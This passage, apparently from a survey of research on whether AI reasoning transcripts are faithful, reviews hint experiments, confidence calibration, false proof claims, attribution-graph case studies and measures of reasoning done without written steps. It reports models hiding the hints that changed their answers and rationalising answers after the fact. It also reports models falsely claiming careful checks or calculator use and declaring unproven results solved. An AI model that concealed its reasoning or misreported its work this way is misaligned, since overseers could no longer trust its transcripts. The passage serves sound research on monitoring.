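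To find out whether a particular step matters, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed its numbers slightly, by between one and three, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They deleted steps that had no numbers. Let *P*(*C*, *s*) be the probability the model gives that answer when stopped after context *C* and step *s*, and let *C*′ and *s*′ be the altered versions. The two effects and the "True-Thinking Score" are

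necessity = *P*(*C*, *s*) − *P*(*C*, *s*′)

sufficiency = *P*(*C*′, *s*) − *P*(*C*′, *s*′)

score = ½ ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

The score includes the second effect because a step can matter without being necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has already reached its answer and then checks it. Altering the check lowers the model's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.98, since the answer is still in the earlier text. But if the earlier numbers are wrong, its confidence is 0.60 with the original check and 0.20 with the altered one. The score is ½(0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.21, mostly because the check would have helped if the model had needed it.

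Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and called steps with a score of 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, only 6.4% of steps from a 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3. Most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, so low scores are not limited to "wait" and "aha".

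Self-checks could also score very low. In one transcript, a model found that the side of an octagon was 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculated it to more decimal places. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005. Because the check agreed with the earlier result, its necessity should be near zero even if the model had done it properly. The low sufficiency is more informative, but if the problem is easy, a model might solve it afresh from the question and ignore both the altered numbers and the check.

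The strongest evidence that models can ignore their own checks comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They altered earlier steps in the reasoning and selected cases where the model's check was still correct but it gave a wrong answer. Shifting the check's hidden states in a direction typical of high-scoring steps corrected up to 51% of these answers. The text contained the information the model needed, but the model had not been using it. Because the researchers selected only cases where the model ignored its check, the results don't show how often this happens.

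### One reversal with several possible histories

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a 2-by-4 rectangle. It writes that the perimeter is 14 and, two lines later, "Wait, that gives 12, not 14." At least five different sequences of events could have produced this passage.

| History | Favoured just before "Wait" | Favoured after the sentence | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
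| The model noticed the error, then wrote "Wait" | 14, with falling confidence | 12 | With "Wait" forbidden, it still corrects itself in other words |
| "Wait" was a habit, and the recalculation it led to found the error | 14 | 12 | With "Wait" forbidden, it usually keeps 14 |
| The model had switched to 12 a line earlier | 12 | 12 | A probe moves from 14 to 12 before "Wait" |
| The model favoured 12 all along, and 14 was a slip | 12 | 12 | A probe favours 12 before the text gives 14, and most reruns from that point write 12 |
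| The model wrote the correction but did not use it | 14 | 14 | Later steps still use 14, and altering the 12 changes nothing |

The sentence marks the moment of change only in the first two histories, and in the second the word came before the doubt. The slip could realistically happen, because Kudo and colleagues found similar slips in Llama 3.2 3B.

Forced answering is a poor way to detect a slip, because a model made to answer just after writing 14 will tend to repeat 14. A probe avoids that problem, but researchers would need to take its reading well before the model writes 12, when the probe is less likely to be detecting only the next word. They would also need to rerun the model many times from each point where they cut the transcript.

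### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A statement like "I have it" is a claim about correctness, so researchers can check it against the facts. They usually test such claims by asking a model to rate its confidence, but a requested rating is not quite the same as a phrase the model produces unprompted.

Sarfati and colleagues compared the stated probabilities of their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model with a probe trained to predict whether each forecast was correct. The two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76. But stated probabilities above 50% were too high, and the average calibration error of the stated probabilities was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. The probe was trained on labelled outcomes, so rescaling the stated probabilities might remove much of the difference.

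Stated confidence is less informative in other settings. The models in Goel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment gave ratings almost entirely at the two extremes, and error rates did not distinguishably differ between them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

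Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that these ratings measure something else. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC(decision to answer or abstain) − AUROC(correctness)

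In four models without extended reasoning, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.26 for ratings in words, but mostly near zero or negative for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens. A gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its rating is low, so Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the later decision but hardly predicted correctness.

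The result also held for four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, on benchmarks up to expert-level questions. In two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer already predicted whether the model would stand by it. On this evidence, "I have it" is a better sign that a model is ready to commit to an answer than that the answer is right. Training might change this. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes teaching reasoning models to state the confidence that a probe reads from their hidden states, though only for factual questions.

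### Claims to have proved something

A proof tests a claim of success more strictly than a numerical answer does, because a single gap can invalidate the proof. In early 2025, reasoning models did well in competitions that checked only the final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of them on problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, and found substantial limitations in their ability to write rigorous ones.

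The problems have become much harder since then, and experts can believe a false proof for a time. In February 2026, OpenAI released ten attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. The company first believed its proof of the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

First Proof's organisers tested four systems themselves in the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert referees graded 39 submissions, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was correct or needed only minor revisions. The referees often found that the proofs covered routine parts meticulously but skipped the hardest step, sometimes presenting it as settled by "standard arguments" or by papers that did not contain the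 claimed result. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an academic system that submitted nine proofs, reports that referees accepted six, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two.

*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run of a multi-model system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared that an open problem was resolved and that a known bound could be improved. The software labeled the attempt "claimed proved" and sent it to three other models to check. Two rejected it on mathematical grounds. The third failed with a technical error, which the software also recorded as a rejection, so the verdict appeared unanimous.

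*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a wrong proof lost as many points as a right one earned, a system would gain by submitting only when its proof was more likely right than wrong. A declaration of success is more informative under such rules than when false declarations carry no penalty.

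*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and the open-weight system Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit anything for five problems and was correct on three of the other five.

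## Whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer

A model can write a correct and complete proof without having found the result by the steps in its transcript. Researchers call a transcript faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer. People often confuse faithful reasoning with reasoning that is correct, convincing or complete.

### Correct, convincing and complete

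Suppose a model choosing among four options for 17 × 24 picks 408 by its last digit alone, then writes out 340 + 68 = 408. The steps are valid, but the model did not use them to choose its answer, so the transcript is unfaithful. Another model, with no options to choose from, writes 17 × 4 = 58, adds 340 and answers 398. If it used the 58 to get that answer, its transcript is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong.

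Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's faithfulness to how the model decides from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting random content words in the input when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness. An answer key can't either, because researchers need to explain wrong decisions as well as right ones. They also want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it fails.

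Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four requirements. The written steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and the reasoning must be sound. Completeness still allows a transcript to leave out most of the internal computation. Soundness fits badly with the other three requirements, because an accurate report of a model's incorrect reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reason incorrectly, but they still call the four requirements jointly necessary.

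*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a transcript can also be faithful when the model wrote it after reaching an answer. For example, a model that recalled an answer may write that it remembers the answer and will now look for a proof, which accurately describes where the answer came from.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Researchers seldom know what process produced an answer, so they cannot compare that process with the written steps. In a hint experiment, they add a possible influence on the answer to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, which reduced accuracy by as much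 as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for whichever option the model had chosen.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
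2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. The researcher counts the hint as having influenced the model only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. For those runs only, a classifier decides whether the transcript acknowledges the hint.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = influenced runs that acknowledge the hint / all influenced runs

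In Anthropic's experiment, when the models used a hint included in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Transcripts that did not mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so the models were probably not leaving it out for brevity.

Young's rates were much higher. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. Young also scored the runs with a keyword search, which accepted any transcript that used language typical of the hint, and a panel of three other models, which judged the rest.

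| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
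| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young observes that models were least open about social pressure and most open about hints that involved breaking rules. The lowest rate, 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation, may be partly an artefact. That hint changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs (11%), and some of those answers might have changed anyway. If a model changed its answer on 9% of questions when asked again, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, 3% of all runs would be wrongly counted as influenced. Leaving out those runs, in which the model had no influence to report, would raise the rate to about 49%. Young used the least random sampling setting, so chance probably had a smaller effect than this.

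The two columns differ most for the professor hint because they measure different things. A model might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same option on other grounds. The keyword search counted that as an acknowledgement, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports that a third method gave an overall rate of 74.4% on the same transcripts, and that the models ranked differently depending on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by another.

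For this reason, there is no single figure for how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges using a hint. Anthropic reported 39%, while Young's two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. Young suggests that the higher figures come from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Readers can also use an acknowledgement rate to interpret a transcript that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint in the prompt decided the answer, and assume that models never cite a hint they did not use. If models acknowledge the hints they use 25% of the time, not mentioning the hint has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers the probability only to 43%. If they acknowledge them 75% of the time, the probability falls to 20%.

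Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In Young's study, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning transcripts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its transcripts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short answer also leaves less room to explain where it came from.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

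Planted hints are artificial, so models might be more faithful on normal questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking questions both ways round, as in "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". One answer has to be yes and the other no. The 2026 revision covers 4,834 such pairs, on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. Each of 15 leading models of the time answered every question ten times.

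The researchers classed a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model had to favour yes or no by at least five points. The correct answer to the version with the lower accuracy had to go against that preference.

In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of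 the time and to the reverse 63% of the time. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), partly because it often declined to answer for lack of information. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it declined much less often, sometimes made up reasons for an answer, and had a slightly higher rate.

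Ambiguous questions can also make a model look inconsistent. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of unfaithful pairs from 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of these questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. This ambiguity could account for all the unfaithful pairs of the best models but not for GPT-4o mini's 13%.

Arcuschin and colleagues call the behaviour implicit post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model first leans towards yes or no and then finds an argument for that answer. But the wording of a question might also affect which facts the model recalls. If the model recalled a wrong release date and reasoned correctly from it, its written steps would be faithful even though the date was wrong. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited, which fits this explanation. In another 18%, only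 the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret many of the other cases as rationalisation too, because the facts tended to change in whichever direction supported the preferred answer. They also found signs of the preference in the hidden states before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues' steered models likewise invented facts to fit an answer. Still, Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the answer or the facts came first.

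### Gaps that look like proof

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithful reasoning in mathematics, in the form of illogical steps that led to a correct answer and that the model never acknowledged as illogical. They used 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a competition for university students, and kept only transcripts with the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the steps on which the written argument depended and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers then checked the steps it flagged by hand.

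One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Only *n* = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for *n* ≥ 2. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

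A real proof has to cover every *n*. For *n* ≥ 3, for example, one can show that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be even. Halving them gives a smaller solution whose numbers must also be even, so the halving could go on forever, which is impossible for positive integers. The case *n* = 2 needs a similar argument with multiples of three.

Reasoning models took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than ordinary models. When the researchers reran problems on which a model had taken a shortcut, it did so again 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% across all problems, so the shortcuts were not random slips. Memorised solutions do not fully explain the shortcuts, because they also appeared on the 2024 Putnam exam, which took place after the models' training data ended.

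Such a transcript may describe how the model reached its answer more accurately than the label "unfaithful" suggests. It shows the model trying one case and then claiming that no case works, which may be exactly how it arrived at *n* = 1. The claim to have examined the constraints carefully is false. Anyone checking whether the theorem is true needs to notice that claim, because it takes the place of a missing proof, much like the "standard arguments" that First Proof's referees found in place of the hardest steps.

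In other cases, the text shows that the written steps did not produce the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the longest side as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the correct perimeter, 30. The written steps would have given 33, so the 13 must have come from computation that the model did not write down. A careful reader can notice this without access to the hidden states. If a model instead recalls the answer and then writes a flawless derivation, the text contains no such clue.

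### Tracing an addition inside the model

These experiments infer the process from a model's behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace it directly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output. They then tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

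For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5", as if from a memorised table of one-digit sums.
3. Later features combined the results. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

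The model gave the answer in one word. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph contained no carrying. The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the last digits, 6 and 9, but it gives the method taught in schools in place of the estimate of size. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

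In this example, the model explained its answer only after giving it, so the explanation is a reconstructed transcript and cannot have helped produce the 95. Barez and colleagues use the example as evidence against chains of thought, although the model had not written one. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, later computation could have used those tokens.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that a model's later explanation of its answer can leave out reasoning that affected the answer. Researchers inserted text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers. When asked about the change, most models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning. Qwen3-235B was a partial exception and disclosed the influence of plausible insertions about 71% of the time.

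### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its working before the answer. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64, and according to the graph, it did compute the square root of 64, which is 8. It kept to the correct answer whatever result the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

The other two problems needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one transcript, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues do not rule out computation that their method missed.

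In the last case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from this claim. Features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, which the model wrote down as the cosine before multiplying by 5 to get 4. Suppressing those features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other results, the written working ended at those. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 would not look suspicious to a reader without a calculator.

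In all three transcripts, an intermediate value is followed by a multiplication, and only the graphs show where the value came from. Even in the backwards case, the written 0.8 may have contributed to the final 4 through the multiplication. The text is misleading because it presents the 0.8 as the value of a cosine.

These cases show that each kind of process can occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful examples. They also studied a small model from 2024, whose written working was much shorter than a reasoning model's.

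### From an omission to a worthless transcript

It is tempting to conclude from the hint experiments that transcripts are no guide to what a model has worked out. Barez and colleagues do not go that far. They found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of the model's reasoning, and they want such papers to verify it, but they still recommend transcripts for communication and monitoring. The stronger conclusion needs five premises:

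1. The hint changed the answer.
2. The model did not acknowledge the hint in its transcript.
3. A transcript that leaves out something that changed the answer is unfaithful.
4. If a transcript is unfaithful in this way, the steps it does contain did not help produce the answer.
5. What is true of multiple-choice questions with planted hints is true of other reasoning, including mathematics.

The experiments support the claim that hints change answers, although some individual changes happen by chance. Whether a transcript counts as acknowledging the hint depends on how the researchers score it, but Young found many unacknowledged hints with every scoring method.

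Barez and colleagues think a faithful transcript must include every important cause of the answer, so by their definition a transcript that omits one is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation in words has to leave things out, and that an omission may show only that the transcript is incomplete. To test this, they sampled many transcripts for each question. When the question included the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 transcripts from Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%.

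That result is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of transcripts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A reader usually has only one transcript, and at that rate it would leave the hint out 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight length limits cause much of the omission, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, where the transcripts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

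Zaman and Srivastava have a better case against the claim that the remaining steps did nothing. They separated the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If *P* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

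direct effect = *P*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *P*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *P*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *P*(*x*, *c*)

For example, the model might give the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning that followed it, 0.35 with only the hint, and 0.40 with only the reasoning. The hint's direct effect would be 0.25, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, would be 0.30. If the reasoning did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

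With the professor hint, the indirect effect, through the written reasoning, was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. When the question's data included an answer key, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests that the models mostly copied the key and justified the answer afterwards. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the answer key's indirect effect was negative, so the model's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

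This method has two weaknesses. Reasoning that ends by naming the hinted option would raise that option's probability even if none of the earlier steps mattered. The judge used to identify transcripts that left out the hint missed about two-thirds of the real mentions of it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on transcripts with no words from the hint and got the same results. They do not report doing this for the indirect effect.

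The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how an unmentioned hint and genuine reasoning can both contribute to an answer. As a model reasons, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to consider next or which objection to take seriously, and a hint can influence each of them without appearing in the text. The written steps would then lead to the answer, and the transcript would omit only why the model chose them over others.

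The last premise is that these results extend to other kinds of reasoning. A hint in a multiple-choice question gives the whole answer as one letter, which the model can adopt without working it out. A sum with several dependent steps has no such shortcut unless the prompt contains the result, and in Kudo and colleagues' experiment the later steps used the values written in earlier ones. Even with hints, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that, in tests on eleven models, hidden use of a hint largely disappeared when the hint was too complex to use without written working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treating a transcript less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that take memory or planning.

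## Whether hard problems force the working into the text

METR's advice to treat a transcript as a scratchpad makes sense only if models need one. Korbak and colleagues give the main argument that they do. A model may reason in writing out of habit, which further training could weaken, or because it can't do the task any other way. The argument from necessity has four premises:

1. A model can perform only a limited number of dependent steps between one token and the next, because it has a fixed number of layers.
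2. Hard problems need more dependent steps than that.
3. On a hard problem, some intermediate results must therefore pass through written tokens.
4. Those tokens mean what they appear to mean, so people can read the results.

If all of this holds, the transcript of a hard problem must contain some of the working behind the answer, in a form people can follow. Korbak and colleagues claim only this, and accept that other important reasoning may stay in the hidden states.

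### More steps than layers

Suppose a model has to start with 3, square it, keep the last three digits, and repeat until it has done 100 squarings. The sequence begins 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 841, and each squaring needs the previous result. Suppose the model has 50 layers and each can do one squaring. (A real model would probably need several layers for each, so its limit would be lower.) By the top layer, it has done 50 squarings and reached 481. Later positions can't use this result in their lower layers, because stored values only move upwards. But if the model writes 481 as a token, the next round can start from 481 in the first layer, and 50 more squarings give the answer, 921.

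More generally, if a task has *D* dependent steps and a model can do at most *L* of them per token, then

intermediate results written ≥ ⌈*D* / *L*⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example, the minimum is 100/50 − 1 = 1. The model has to write one of its 99 intermediate results, and the other 98 could stay in the hidden states. The layer limit therefore guarantees occasional checkpoints rather than a full record.

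A large intermediate result takes more tokens to write out, because each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, which is enough for a five-digit number but not for a long formula.

Opaque serial depth measures how much dependent computation a model can do out of sight. Google DeepMind defines it as the longest path through the computation that avoids any readable bottleneck, such as a written token, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on that definition. In a standard Transformer, this depth depends mainly on the number of layers. A longer text gives the model more positions to compute at but does not lengthen the path between one written result and the next.

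It is much harder to say how many steps a problem needs. In the squaring example, the results repeat every 20 squarings once the sequence reaches 81, so the 100th result is the same as the 20th. A model that had learned this pattern could do the whole task within its 50 layers without writing out any steps.

Working in parallel can also shorten a chain. Suppose the prompt contains a table that sends each number to another number, and the model has to follow it for 1,000 lookups. Doing them one at a time takes 1,000 dependent steps. But the model can work on every entry of the table at once. In the first round it finds where two lookups lead from each entry, in the second it finds where four lead, and by the tenth it has reached 1,024. So *D* has to be the length of the shortest chain that any method allows, not the number of steps in the obvious method, and nobody knows that length for most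 mathematics problems.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

Researchers can instead stop a model from writing any working and see which problems it still solves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with competition mathematics in late 2025. He expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. For the best models he tested, the horizon was a few minutes.

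To estimate a horizon, researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. One common form is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p*(*t*) is the model's success rate, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer.

The horizon rose sharply in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes measurements on competition mathematics by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The horizon was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the new figure might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

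*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar figure from a separate test. Astra was told to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning tokens. The test used 31 sets of short-answer tasks, five of which appear below.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Estimated horizon in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 100% | Too easy to estimate |
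| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 15% | 15 seconds |

The mathematics figure comes from 897 problems and has a 95% interval of 17 to 41 minutes, which includes the institute's estimate. The overall horizon is much less certain, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the task sets and few tasks were long enough to make it fail. A curve fitted to the real data gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten invented sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one of these tasks. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

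Their conclusion that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes therefore depends heavily on this assumption. The fitted curve also matches the assumption poorly. With *h* = 18.7 minutes and *b* = 0.554, it gives a success rate of about 26% on two-hour tasks, but the researchers had assumed complete failure on the invented tasks of that length.

These figures don't measure how many dependent steps a problem takes. Astra's horizon is almost a hundred times longer for competition mathematics than for KenKen, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to what the model can do in its layers. A competition problem can take someone 20 minutes because they have to find the right trick, but a model that recognises the trick may need only a short calculation. Solving a KenKen usually means trying a number, following the consequences and going back if they conflict, which takes many dependent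 steps even when a person can do it quickly.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes informal tests on questions that require several facts in sequence. Without written reasoning, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still failed some questions. The post acknowledges that Astra may have answered some questions without doing every step internally.

More problems are now easy enough to solve without written working. On these estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would usually have to write some working to solve a problem that takes a good student 15 minutes, while Astra often would not. If Astra does write out a solution to such a problem, the layer limit is no longer a reason to think that the written steps produced the answer.

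### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Another way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it and replaced it with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, or after an error is inserted, it probably did not depend on the part that was removed or changed. Rewording tests whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Filler tests whether a model benefits from the extra computation at each new token, whatever the token is.

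The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Neither the particular wording nor the additional computation seemed to explain why written reasoning improved accuracy. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written. This is expected under the argument from necessity, since a task that a small model can't do without writing may be easy for a large one.

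Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that filler could help a model trained to use it. Their small models wrote rows of dots before answering and solved artificial problems that they couldn't solve by answering at once, such as whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models needed special training to do this, and the problems consisted of many independent checks that a model can carry out in parallel.

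Astra benefits from filler on ordinary mathematics. In the time-horizon tests, the researchers added a list of numbers counting up from 1 after each question and again made the model answer immediately. On competition mathematics, a list of ten numbers raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, 100 numbers by 9.5 and 500 numbers by 12.4. A list of 1,000 gave no further improvement. The numbers gave no information about the problem, so the gain seems to come from computation in the hidden states at those positions.

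This result also eases the worry about contamination, because a list of numbers should not have helped Astra recall more memorised answers. But filler can affect answers in ways other than giving the model room to compute, since it changes the prompt and the researchers told the model it was there. On one set of numerical strategy questions, adding ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points. The steady rise in mathematics accuracy as the list got longer is therefore better evidence of useful computation than any single score.

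If a model with 50 layers reads 500 filler tokens, it can explore 500 possibilities side by side, but the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can chain together. In the squaring example, 500 filler tokens would still leave the model at 481. Filler does weaken the link between how much a model has computed and how much it has written about it. A model could examine many approaches to a problem and mention only one of them, or none, in its text.

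### Whether the words mean what they say

Even if a model has to write down its intermediate results, it might write them in a form that people misread. The fourth premise relies on models' habit of using words in their ordinary senses.

Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues found in 2025 that a written trace can help a model without being a correct account of the problem. They trained small models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the record of a search and then giving the route. In one version, they paired each training maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models solved new mazes about as well as models trained on correct records, and sometimes did better on mazes unlike those in training.

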